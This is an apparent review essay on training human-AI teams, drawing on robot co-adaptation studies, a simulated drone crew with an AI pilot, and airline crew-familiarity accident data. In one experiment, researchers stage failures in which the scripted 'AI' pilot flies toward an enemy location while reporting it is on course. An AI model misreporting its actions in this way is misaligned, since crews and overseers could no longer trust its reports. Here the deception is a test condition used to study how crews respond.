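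Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022), in *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, show that some of what an agent learns with one person can help the next person. In their task, a person and an agent each control one axis of a robot arm and must bring a laser dot to a target and slow it down there. For eight participants, the agent learned from scratch. For another eight, it initially took 70% of its moves from an agent trained with one of the researchers, who had about ten hours of experience. That share fell by one percentage point per training game.

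Borrowing from an expert's agent halved the training time for new participants, and they felt that the teamwork was more fluent. The expert's agent presumably supplied knowledge useful with any partner, such as when to brake. This suggests that an AI could train on the task with skilled people first and with the person it will serve only in the last part. However, no group worked with the expert's agent unchanged, so the experiment does not show whether that last part is worth doing.

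The best swap design among these studies used only people. In *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* (Heidersberger, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), 44 participants worked in pairs to move a metal ring along a bent wire without touching it. After 15 trials with one partner, everyone did 15 more with the same partner and 15 with a new one, in random order. The new partner had already practised with somebody else, so both members of each new pair knew the task.

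Scores on the first trial were higher with the familiar partner (p = 0.037). From the fourth trial on, the difference was no longer significant. Trials averaged 23 seconds, so the new pairs caught up after little more than a minute of moving together. One reason may be that the familiar pairs had stopped improving, possibly because of fatigue.

Heidersberger and colleagues also scored speed and accuracy separately. People were about equally fast with old and new partners, but with a new partner they touched the wire about as often as when they first worked in pairs. General skill at the task apparently carried over, but fine coordination had to develop again. People also felt more rushed with the new partner.

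Replacing one member of each pair with an AI would test co-training directly. Recovery might be slower than with two people, who can both adjust to a new partner. If the AI's behaviour is fixed, the person has to make all the adjustments.

### How readily people change strategy

Nikolaidis and Shah presented cross-training as mutual adaptation. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) later classed it as one-way, because the robot learns what the person prefers without considering that the person might be willing to change. They give the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor works better if the robot faces the door, but someone new to the job may turn the table the other way.

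In this model, a person follows one of a few strategies and remembers only the most recent steps. Whenever the robot is following a different strategy, the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability $\alpha$, called adaptability. It ranges from 0, for a person who never switches, to 1, for a person who switches immediately.

The robot doesn't know a new partner's $\alpha$, so it tries its own strategy and observes what happens. Suppose it considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely and can see clearly which strategy the person is following. It then expects a 50% chance that the person will switch. If the person refuses, the robot lowers the probability of each value in proportion to the chance of switching it implied, and the expected chance drops to 25%. After a second refusal it is about 17%. If the robot needs the person's cooperation to move the table, it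 soon does better by giving in.

A robot arm that a person steers by joystick could ignore the joystick, so Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, added a penalty for disagreeing with the person. Participants chose which of two bottles the arm should pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. The robot would earn 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the person's choice, but lose up to 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. At the maximum penalty, about three steps of disagreement would cancel the one-point gain.

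The experiment had 51 participants, who each did the task three times with one kind of robot. With the robot that estimated their adaptability, 9 of 16 people went for the better bottle on the last attempt. With a robot that followed the person's wishes, only 2 of 17 ever changed their goal. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A third robot always went to the better bottle whatever the person did, and people trusted it less than the one that estimated their adaptability. Part of that difference may come from the instructions, because the researchers warned people in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" but do not mention warning the third group.

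This approach handles a change of partner better than cross-training does. The table-carrying robot stores everything it learns about a person's willingness to change in its estimate of $\alpha$, so when a new person arrives, it can reset that estimate and keep its knowledge of the task. Adaptability also seems to be partly a personal trait. In a further experiment with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a hallway.

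The method relies on the designers specifying which strategy is better. With a pure convention, no strategy is better than another, so the useful approach is for one side to lead and the other to follow.

### Training without two learners at once

NestRL, a training scheme by Biswas and colleagues, produces such leaders and followers. Only one side learns at a time. In their kitchen game with three recipes, training begins with hand-written level 0 programs, each of which plays in a fixed way. Level 1 agents train with these programs and learn to work out which recipe their partner is making. The researchers then freeze the level 1 agents and use them to train a level 2 agent. A frozen agent can still respond to what its partner does during a game, but its rules for responding no longer change.

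Level 1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level 2 agent, trained with partners that wait, learned to commit first and did so in about 80% of episodes. When it led, its partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time. The same division of roles would solve the dropped telephone call, with one person calling back while the other waits.

Freezing also removes the reason to invent private signals, like the ingredients placed on the counter in the hidden-recipe kitchens, because a frozen partner never learns to respond to a new signal. Biswas and colleagues prove that private signals cannot arise at any level if the level 0 programs contain none, every learner does as well as possible with each of its partners, and those partners stay frozen.

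The theorem defines a private signal as part of a way of playing that is incompatible with every other successful way, so it does not cover a habit that works with all the training partners but fails with many people. It also assumes the best possible play, which real training only approximates. And a developer can freeze software but not a person, who keeps learning throughout joint practice, so the proof would not apply to co-training with a pilot.

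In simulations, nine jointly trained agents succeeded in every episode with the partners they had trained with, but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other training runs. For agents of six designs trained by the nested method, success rates fell by only 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. Some jointly trained agents failed together even though they had settled on the same recipe, which Biswas and colleagues think suggests they relied on private signals. Narrow practice could also explain the failures, as Gessler and colleagues found it did for many failures in simpler kitchens.

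Twenty-five people then each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, an existing method for adapting to unfamiliar partners. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it, but their ratings of how proactive the two agents seemed did not differ significantly.

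The nested training probably matters more than the agent's design. In simulations with adaptive partners, PACE's success rate rose from 56% to 83% when the researchers trained it with the nested method, close to NestRL's 82%.

Neither agent had trained with the people in the study, so the results bear on G. They suggest that a general AI can become a good partner within a few minutes, which leaves less for co-training to add. However, the rise over five episodes could have come from the agent interpreting the person's behaviour better or from the person learning to let the agent choose the recipe.

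### How little is known about longer partnerships

Researchers do not agree on what to call this process. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that some researchers use "co-" to mean "collaborative" and others "mutual", and that many treat co-learning and co-adaptation as the same thing. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* gives a stricter definition, in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models concurrently while working together.

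Kumar and colleagues classed about 84% of the studies they reviewed as two-way adaptation, but they had set out to collect such studies, so the figure is a poor measure of how common this research is. In the broader selection that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, mutual adaptation was the rarest of the four arrangements described earlier. Many of the studies are also small. Those Kumar and colleagues list include experiments with one, two and seven participants.

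The studies were also short. Cross-training lasted three rounds, Shafti and colleagues' participants trained for less than an hour, and people in the NestRL study played ten episodes with each agent. These results don't show how a pilot and an aircraft would work together after a year. Even over short periods, predictions about how a partnership will develop can be wrong. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa expected that if the robot gave way to people who at first refused to adapt, they would trust it more and then become more willing to follow it. An experiment with 43 people who carried the table repeatedly did not support this.

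Moghaddam and Alipour call for studies that keep the same partners together over repeated episodes and compare the pair's performance in each episode with what the better partner could have done alone. They also want researchers to track how people's reliance on the AI changes over time, since repeated exposure to its advice can erode the knowledge that made the person useful to the team. If researchers swapped partners between pairs at the end of such a study, they could also measure how much of what each pair had built up depended on staying together.

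## Preparing people for an AI teammate without training the AI on them

A developer can leave the AI as it is and prepare the people, rather than train the AI with each person. Every pilot in a squadron, for example, would fly with a copy of the same software and learn to predict it from a manual, a course or practice flights. What a pilot learned about one copy would hold for the others, so a pilot who changed aircraft would have almost nothing to relearn. But this provides only half of mutual predictability, because the software would be no better at predicting the pilot on the hundredth flight than on the first.

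In the break-even formula, preparing people raises G, the score with an AI that anyone can use. In the earlier invented example, co-training was worthwhile if the trained partner was present more than 60% of the time. If a course raised G from 70 to 75 and left the other scores unchanged, that threshold would rise to 80%. For a fair comparison, the co-trained pilots would also take the course, which might improve their scores.

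### Information the AI pilot did not pass on

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated drone with a crew of three. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports an experiment in which an AI served as the pilot.

The crew photographs targets on the ground and communicates by text. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera. After the shot, the photographer reports whether the picture is good. Each member has information that the others need, so the crew works faster if people send it before anyone asks.

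Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had an AI pilot built on a computer model of human cognition, and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right moments.

| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
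| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the AI did about as well overall as crews with a novice, and their mission scores did not differ significantly. But the AI flew worse than the novices, and its crews took longer over each target. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the same AI had averaged 889, better than the human novices. Its score fell by almost a third when its crewmates were people, much as self-play agents do worse with partners they did not train with. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, because the AI stopped responding to its crewmates in four missions.

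Crews with the AI also exchanged the fewest status updates. Over the five missions, crews with a novice pilot cut their questions about one another's status from 14.2 to 7.4, while crews with the AI did not reduce theirs. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that crews with the AI never learned to coordinate without asking. However, those crews asked only 5.5 questions in the first mission, so they had little room to cut down. The shortage of updates is better evidence of the problem.

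The AI's habits may have spread to the people. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, attribute the pattern to entrainment, in which the timing and content of one member's messages draw the others into the same rhythm. A pilot that rarely sends information leads the navigator and photographer to send less too. The exchanges may also have been stilted because the researchers gave participants a template for writing to the AI, which had trouble with ordinary phrasing.

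People's beliefs about the pilot also matter. In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half the crews that their human pilot was an AI. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, as if they felt a greater need for control, but in later missions they reported lower workload.

### Training people to send information sooner

If a poor communicator can make a crew perform worse, a good one might help it perform better. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 60 participants in 30 crews, each with a navigator and a photographer. They told participants that the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. This let them stage failures and meant that the "AI" learned nothing about its crewmates.

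Everyone went through a 30-minute slide course and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions:

- **Control training** covered the controls, the roles and the basic sequence of messages.
- **Coordination training** also showed participants what information each member had and encouraged them to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
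- **Calibration training** warned participants that the AI was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent. During practice the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.

Five missions followed, with two failures in each mission after the first. Some were equipment failures, such as when the photographer's screen lost its flight data and a crewmate had to pass the figures on. Others were failures of the pilot, which kept misunderstanding messages or, in a simulated hijacking, flew toward an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. Crews had 5.5 to 10 minutes to overcome each failure.

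In Johnson and colleagues' study, crews with coordination training were more likely than control crews to overcome pilot failures (p = .024), but the three groups did about equally well on equipment failures (p = .853). Calibration training did not improve performance on either kind of failure. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures.

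The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of failure required different responses from the crew. When the pilot was confused, a crew mostly had to keep supplying accurate information promptly, which the coordination training had taught. An equipment failure forced the crew to route information through someone who did not normally provide it, and practising the normal routine faster did not prepare anyone for that.

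Coordination training also made crews more efficient at the targets than control training did (p = .007), though not significantly more efficient than calibration training did. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores. The clearest change was in communication, where crews with coordination training sent more information per request than either of the other groups.

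After the last mission, crews with calibration training agreed more strongly than other crews with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warnings had prepared them for the failures. But a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference, and higher trust was not necessarily more accurate, since the pilot failed in the same ways for every group. Accurate trust also had little use in this task because only the pilot could steer the drone, so a crew that doubted the pilot could only keep trying or give up.

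Sending information before anyone asks is useful with almost any teammate, as are the skills that crew resource management teaches flight crews. The experiment included a mild test of whether the habit carries over, because the pilot in the missions was slower to share information than the one in the practice session. The crews kept their better habits with the slower pilot, but this was a small change because the task and the pilot's role stayed the same.

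### Reading about the AI or practising with it

An advantage of a fixed AI is that a single written description of how it works can serve everybody. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared a written description with direct practice. The 60 participants were university students and faculty aged 18 to 39, all with video game experience.

Each participant flew one aircraft in a simple surveillance game while a rule-based AI flew another. They had four minutes to classify targets as neutral or hostile and then identify the hostile targets' weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range and risking damage. The AI's aircraft withstood damage better than the participant's, so it made sense to have the AI identify the weapons.

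Twenty people read a six-page document about the AI's strengths and weaknesses and how it chose its targets and route. The document was modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe machine learning models. Another twenty had a practice round with the AI, and the remaining twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

| | Commands only | Document | Practice round |
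|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Questions right about the AI's behaviour, of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Both prepared groups were quicker than the unprepared group to send the AI after the weapons, and those who had read the document were the quickest. The difference was largest in the first two rounds. By the last two, the unprepared group was moving toward the same strategy, having learned in eight minutes of play much of what the others learned beforehand. The three groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

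The document and the practice round led people to take different risks. Readers of the document tended to leave all the weapons to the AI and keep their own aircraft safe. This usually earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. A team could earn up to about 1,260 more by finishing early, but only if the person went after some weapons, because the AI could not identify them all in time. People who had practised with the AI were more willing to take such risks and to try letting the AI set its own priorities.

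Bowers and colleagues see the readers' caution as a drawback because it kept them from the highest scores, but it might be an advantage in dangerous work. Many of the people who risked their own aircraft lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, and the readers reached the same average with less variation. The difference in variation was not statistically significant, so a larger study would have to confirm it.

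People also learned different things about the AI from practice than from reading. About 90% of those who had practised with it correctly answered a quiz question about whether it would make a detour to identify nearby targets on its way to another area, compared with 80% of those who had read the document. The AI moved to the most crowded quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unidentified targets than the next. When a question described a lead of six, fewer than half of each group answered correctly, including the people who had read about the rule. In interviews, most participants said that the formulas behind the AI's priorities were too complex to use during the game.

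A good description therefore does not need to be complete. Participants most often valued knowing how the AI chose its route and targets, which let them anticipate its actions, and knowing what it did better or worse than they did. Eight of the document's readers still needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and some time for free experimentation, but they did not test this combination.

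The results suggest that information can replace some practice with a partner, as it did for groups of people learning to assemble radios. But the AI in this game followed a few fixed rules that fit on six pages. The behaviour of an AI trained by reinforcement learning is much harder to describe. Lyons and colleagues warn that the most capable AI teammates may be the hardest to understand, and that people and machines may both have to adapt. People might depend more on practice with such an AI.

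### Guided practice

People don't necessarily use practice time to get to know the AI. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual reality game in which players run two train networks. Players could ask an AI agent aloud to build lines or move trains, or do everything by hand. All eight volunteers in the first study completed the same tutorial. Four then practised however they liked. The other four had scaffolded practice, in which an experimenter guided them at first. In one session they asked the agent for specific actions on a schedule, and in the next they used it every 30 seconds for an action of their choice.

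In later test sessions, all four people with guided practice used the agent, making about one request for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four who had practised freely used it. In a second study, all five volunteers who received guided practice also used it.

But the players with guided practice did not deliver more passengers. With four people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit. The agent also may not have been much help, or the other players may have learned more about designing a network while working by hand. Wu and colleagues suggest that free practice might be the better preparation for an AI that needs little direction.

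Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, compared the two kinds of practice in a logistics task. Guided practice again led people to work with the agent much more, and this time their teams also tended to score higher. Using the agent made the greatest difference in the most critical periods of the game. This may help explain the mixed results, because people who are required to make a request every 30 seconds get used to the agent but don't learn when they need it.

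### Learning one AI or learning to work with any

Someone who does well after these preparations may have become a better teammate in general or may just know one AI well. The experiments can't show which, because apart from the change in the drone pilot's timing, nobody prepared with one AI and then worked with another. The difference would matter as soon as the AI changed. For example, a person who learned in Bowers and colleagues' game to send the AI into danger would make a serious mistake by doing the same with a more fragile aircraft.

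Experience with other AI systems may mislead people, though the evidence is weak. Among participants who had read about Bowers and colleagues' AI or practised with it, those with a background in AI or machine learning answered an average of 1.45 of the three questions about it correctly, compared with 2.11 for the others. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the participants with this background relied on preconceptions that did not fit this AI. In the group with no preparation, people with such a background did somewhat better than the rest. General knowledge of AI may therefore help people make a first guess about a system but then make it harder for them to learn its particulars.

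*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigates whether training can efficiently teach people the teamwork skills they need to work with AI agents in general. To find out whether such skills transfer, researchers could prepare one group with AI A and another with AI B, then test both groups, and a third with no preparation, on working with B. If the group prepared with A did as well as the group prepared with B, it would have learned something general. If it did no better than the unprepared group, it would have learned only about A. If it did worse than the unprepared group, the habits it learned with A would have been harmful.

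A fourth group, in which each person worked with an AI trained on them, would supply the other missing comparison. None of the AIs in these experiments learned about their human teammates, so the results show how much preparation helps people work with a shared AI, but not whether co-training would help more. For example, an AI that had learned which photographer forgets to report back could ask that person sooner and leave the others alone.

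### Official advice and military practice

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, list ten research gaps in the training chapter of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The report warns that methods developed for human teams may not suit teams that include an AI, and calls for researchers to test each method again. Three methods dominate the research on human teams: drilling a standard procedure, teaching members one another's jobs, and disrupting practice so that the team has to adapt.

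Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The committee saw AI's limited understanding of natural language as an obstacle to team training. The AI drone pilot of 2016 needed messages that followed a template, but Wu and colleagues' players could speak to their agent. The committee also asked whether people need training on what an AI is and what it can do. Bowers and colleagues' results suggest that such training helps mainly at the start, at least with a simple AI.

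Johnson and colleagues' experiment, which appeared shortly before the report, bears on two more of the committee's concerns. The committee wanted researchers to explore using the AI teammate as a coach, and the scripted pilot's example improved how crews communicated. The committee also wanted teams to practise with an AI that makes mistakes. The calibration training included a mild version of this, with one slow response and a warning, but it did not help crews overcome more failures. Practice with several realistic failures might work better.

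The committee could not say when teams should practise a standard procedure and when they should practise with varied conditions. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest a partial answer. Drilling the routine helped crews handle a confused pilot, but not a breakdown in the routine itself. The National Academies report that, for human teams, practice with disruptions has sometimes worked better than learning one another's jobs.

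Preparing people for a shared AI is also an ongoing task. The committee expects AI teammates to keep gaining new skills, so instructors will have to keep reassessing the training. When a developer updates software that a whole squadron uses, every pilot's knowledge may go out of date at once, but one revised manual could serve them all. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends using reviews after each task to update both the AI and the procedures people follow. A developer could do this for a shared AI by pooling all its users' experience, without tuning any copy to one person.

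The US Air Force's plans for uncrewed wingmen involve common procedures and control passing between operators, which fits this approach better than co-training. A drone that had learned what one pilot meant by an order would have to discard that meaning when the next pilot took over. It could load a profile of whoever was in command, but the pilot taking over would have to know that its behaviour had changed.

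## Familiar and newly formed flight crews

Airlines have long trained pilots to work with any colleague, as the Air Force plans to do with its drones. This lets a captain and a first officer who have never met fly together safely. They soon change partners. Figures in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) imply that pilots at one large US airline flew about 36 flights with a partner before changing, and pilots at a small one flew fewer than ten.

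In the break-even formula, newly formed crews correspond to G and familiar crews to D. The difference between G and D is what practice with a particular partner adds when both people already know the job and share a set of procedures.

### How airlines make strangers predictable

Airlines set shared rules that settle in advance much of how a crew will work together. Without these rules, a first officer flying with a captain she had never met would have to find out which jobs the captain expects her to do, when they will speak, which steps they tend to forget, what they would do in an emergency and how they take criticism.

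| Tool | How it works | What Ana no longer has to learn about Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Standard roles | One pilot flies while the other reads checklists, makes call-outs and watches for mistakes. They usually swap on alternate flights. | Which jobs Carla will do and which she will leave to Ana |
| Fixed call-outs | The monitoring pilot announces set points, such as 1,000 feet above the airfield. | When Carla will speak, and what it means if she doesn't |
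| Checklists | The crew confirms a list of settings before a stage of the flight such as take-off. | Which steps Carla tends to forget |
| Briefings | The captain explains before take-off what each pilot will do if they have to abort it. | What Carla plans to do in the emergencies they discuss |
| CRM | Courses teach pilots to share information, question doubtful orders and anticipate problems. | Whether Carla expects to hear objections |
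| Full-crew simulator sessions | A whole crew flies a realistic trip on which something goes wrong. | How someone with Carla's training is likely to act under pressure |

*Human Factors* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a procedure for altitude changes. A pilot who changes the aircraft's altitude says the new figure aloud and keeps pointing at the altitude indicator until the other pilot points at it too and repeats the figure. With this procedure, neither pilot has to know how attentive the other usually is.

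The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airline pilots to complete CRM training by March 1998. A course taken at one airline also counted at another, but the courses varied. GAO found that under the older of two sets of training rules, the FAA suggested topics but gave its inspectors no standards for judging a course.

Clayton Foushee, a psychologist who studied flight crews at NASA, said in a talk published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1990) that the simulator sessions prepare crews for unusual combinations of events. Almost all accidents involve such combinations, and no airline can write a procedure for each one. In a good session, the crew handles paperwork, radio calls and an unexpected problem in real time, and each decision affects the rest of the trip. The best problems have no single right answer. Foushee once saw a captain shine a flashlight on the simulator's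 windshield to look for ice. He said instructors should not warn the crew or stop the exercise to make a point.

### What a pilot still has to find out

Procedures help only if pilots follow them. In 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, the NTSB identified 302 crew errors. The most common were procedural errors (73), often a missed call-out or a neglected checklist. Another 70 were failures to notice or challenge the other pilot's mistake, and 31 of the 37 accidents involved at least one such failure.

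The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about the same accidents, explains why first officers find it hard to object. They may worry that the captain will see a question about a decision as a challenge to his or her authority. It is also hard to know when to object if the captain's mistake is a failure to act, such as not breaking off an unstable approach to the runway. No single moment calls for an objection, so the first officer can keep waiting and hoping that the captain will notice. Of 28 poor tactical decisions that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act.

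GAO cites a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. The aircraft flew into a sudden change of wind, and the captain, who was not flying and had probably become disoriented, told the first officer to push the nose down. The first officer did not question the order. Foushee describes a simulator experiment in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach. About a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground because nobody took control.

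It is unclear how far CRM has solved this problem. In the NTSB's accidents, the captain was flying in 30 of 37 cases, which left the junior pilot to catch the mistakes. *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (Becker, 2024) found that the captain was also flying in most serious events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020, and reports that pilots remain reluctant to take the controls from a colleague. But *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* (Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues) found that the captain was the assigned flying pilot in only 22 of 49 major US accidents between 1991 and 2010. That count excludes accidents in which the captain had taken over from the first officer, which lowers the figure.

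Captains also differ in personality, which affected crews' errors in a full-crew simulation reported in *Personality Factors in Flight Operations* (Chidester, Kanki and colleagues, 1990). A few days together could teach Ana how Carla takes criticism, which she can't learn from a checklist. So familiarity could help even in a highly standardised job.

### Tired crews that flew better

The best-known evidence that familiarity helps flight crews came from an experiment about fatigue. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) had 20 volunteer airline crews fly a realistic simulated trip that included a mechanical fault, which sharply increased their workload. Half the crews flew it two to three hours after finishing a demanding three-day stretch of short flights, and the other half flew it right after at least three days off.

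The crews coming off duty were significantly more tired, as the researchers expected. But an expert observer generally rated their flying significantly better on several aspects of safety, and they communicated significantly more. They also made fewer serious operational errors, according to a passage about the study on the blog Isegoria.

The work schedule could explain this, because most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while most of the rested crews had not recently flown together. When the researchers regrouped the crews by whether they had recently flown together, fatigue mattered far less than familiarity. According to the NTSB, the familiar crews performed significantly better and, in particular, made fewer serious errors.

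Regrouping the crews cannot fully separate the effects of fatigue and familiarity, because the schedule produced few rested crews that had just flown together and few tired crews that had not. Fatigue probably hurt the familiar crews' performance, so the benefit of familiarity may be larger than the comparison suggests. But the familiar crews also had the advantage of recent practice. Pilots who have flown for three days in a row may be sharper than pilots back from three days off, whoever they fly with.

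These crews also talked more after three days together, even though they had presumably become better at anticipating each other. This doesn't fit one argument for co-training, that partners who can predict each other need fewer messages. Perhaps people volunteer more information to someone they know, or find it easier to raise a doubt. If so, a drop in messages would be weak evidence that a human-AI pair is learning to work together.

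### Accidents on the first day together

The NTSB looked for the same pattern in real accidents. From 1978 to 1990, larger US airlines were involved in 293 accidents, 75 of which received a major investigation. The NTSB selected the 37 of those 75 in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. For 15 of these, records showed whether the pilots were on their first day together, and for 16, whether they were on their first flight together.

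To find out how common new pairings normally are, the NTSB asked four airlines how long crews stayed together in a randomly chosen month of 1993. If a crew stays together for $n$ flights on average, about $1/n$ of all flights are a crew's first together. The same calculation works with days instead of flights, and two of the airlines could supply figures in days.

| | Accidents with data | Large airline 1 | Large airline 2 | Small passenger airline | Small cargo airline |
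|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight together | 7 of 16 (44%) | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| First day together | 11 of 15 (73%) | 6.8% | – | 30.3% | – |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these figures. Even at the highest rates in the table, a random sample of 16 flights would include seven or more first flights less than once in a thousand tries, and the same is true of 11 first days in a sample of 15. Taken literally, the figures imply that a crew's first flight together is between 7 and 27 times as dangerous as a later one. An effect that large would be surprising in a job with so many standard procedures, which is a reason to check the data carefully.

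More than half the accidents lack a record of the crew's history. If investigators tended to record it more often when the pilots were new to each other, the percentages are too high. In the worst case, none of the accidents without a record happened to a new crew. Crews' first flights together would then account for 7 of the 37 accidents, or 19%, still well above the highest rate at any of the four airlines. Their first days together would account for 11 of the 37, or 30%, about the same as at the small passenger airline.

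The comparison rates are also limited because they cover only four airlines in a single month, three years after the last accident. Inexperience could also explain part of the pattern. More than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in that job, and if airlines often use junior pilots to fill gaps in the schedule, those pilots will fly with strangers more often. The NTSB could not tell whether the accident group was unusually inexperienced, because experience varied so much among the first officers at the four airlines.

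It did rule out one alternative explanation. The captain was flying in a large number of the accidents, and many captains choose to do the flying themselves on the first trip with a new partner, which could have accounted for the new pairings. But in 7 of the 12 captain-flown accidents with data, the crew had flown together before.

A further weakness is that the NTSB chose only accidents in which it had faulted the crew. If new pairings cause accidents because the pilots work together badly, they should be less common in accidents for which investigators did not fault the pilots. Boss and colleagues made this comparison for 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. In 25 of the 46 with data (54%), the crew was on the first day of its current pairing. That share was almost the same whether or not investigators had faulted the pilots (p = 0.923).

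This result weakens the NTSB's argument. An engine is no more likely to fail with a new crew, so accidents that pilots did not cause should fall on first days about as often as first days occur. By that measure, first days were much more common than the NTSB's estimates suggest, and accidents involving pilot error did not happen disproportionately on them. The measure is crude, however. At most 16 accidents did not involve pilot error, and with so few, the share that fell on first days could easily be off by 20 points. Familiar crews may also prevent more mechanical problems from becoming accidents, which would make new crews overrepresented in the accidents without pilot error.

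Boss and colleagues conclude that accident rates were higher when crews were less familiar, but they had no figures on how often such crews fly. They also report that 54% of crews were on their first pairing, but by their own counts, 13 of the 24 crews (54%) had flown together before and 11 (46%) were on their first pairing.

### Fixed crews with more minor errors

Some military crews stay together indefinitely, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with airline crews. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, compared nine of these "fixed" crews with eight "formed" crews, which had been together only a short time. All the crews flew the same mission, including an in-flight emergency, in a simulator of the KC-135, a US Air Force refueling tanker. Trained observers recorded the crews' errors and how well they used CRM skills.

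Fixed crews made an average of 4.4 minor errors per mission, compared with 2.6 for newly formed crews (p = 0.036). The two groups did not differ in major errors or in crew resource management (CRM) behaviour. Barker and colleagues suggest a possible "familiarity decline", in which crews get worse once their members know each other too well.

This is weak evidence because it comes from only 17 crews. A p-value of 0.036 is modest when only one of several tested outcomes shows a difference. The study found no difference in major errors, but these are probably too rare to compare across so few missions. If squadrons decided which crews stayed together, the fixed crews may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to familiarity.

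### Can both results be right?

The two simulator experiments cover different stages of a partnership. In the NASA study, crews with little or no recent experience together did worse than crews with about three days of it. In the tanker study, crews with a short history did better than crews with a long one. A crew could improve quickly over its first few flights and then deteriorate over the following months. Research groups and sports teams seem to follow a similar long-run pattern. But neither study observed the same crew at both stages, so this trajectory for flight crews is a guess based on two separate comparisons.

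Complacency is the usual explanation for the later decline, but Foushee argued that people use the word too loosely. A complacent pilot lacks motivation, while a "mindless" one has repeated a task so often that they respond automatically, for example by answering "checked" to a checklist item without looking. Because mindlessness comes from repetition, a pilot would be prone to it with any partner. A decline that affects only fixed crews needs a cause that involves the partner. For example, Ana might stop checking Carla's settings because she has never found one wrong.

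Another possibility is that fixed crews take shortcuts, which would explain why minor errors rose without any visible effect on major ones. After a year together, Ana may know from Carla's hand movements that Carla has seen the altitude, and both may stop saying it aloud. An observer with a standard score sheet would count each omission as a minor error. The shortcut would also be specific to the two of them, so it could cause problems when either flew with somebody else.

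Researchers could swap members between fixed crews to test whether the extra errors came from shortcuts or from trusting a familiar partner too much. Shortcuts should confuse the new partners until they returned to the standard calls, while errors from too much trust should become less frequent. Barker and colleagues did not report a swap.

The early gain is somewhat better supported than the later decline, but less well than its reputation suggests. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 20 crews, since the later accident data weaken the NTSB's case. If the gain is real and confined to the first flight together, airlines can get most of it through scheduling. Keeping pilots together for 36 flights instead of nine or ten cuts the share of flights that are a pair's first from 10.5% to 2.8%, which removes 73% of the extra risk, however large that risk is. Permanent pairs would remove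 the rest but expose crews to any later decline.

### From a second pilot to an AI

The procedures should transfer well to AI teammates. A developer can program roles, call-outs and repeated readings into software, which would perform them on every flight. If the AI missed a call-out, that would be a clearer sign of trouble than a missed call-out from a colleague who sometimes forgets.

Identical software would also mean fewer first days together, because a pilot who changed aircraft would still work with the same AI. Co-training would remove this advantage, since the person and the AI would have a new first day with every change of partner.

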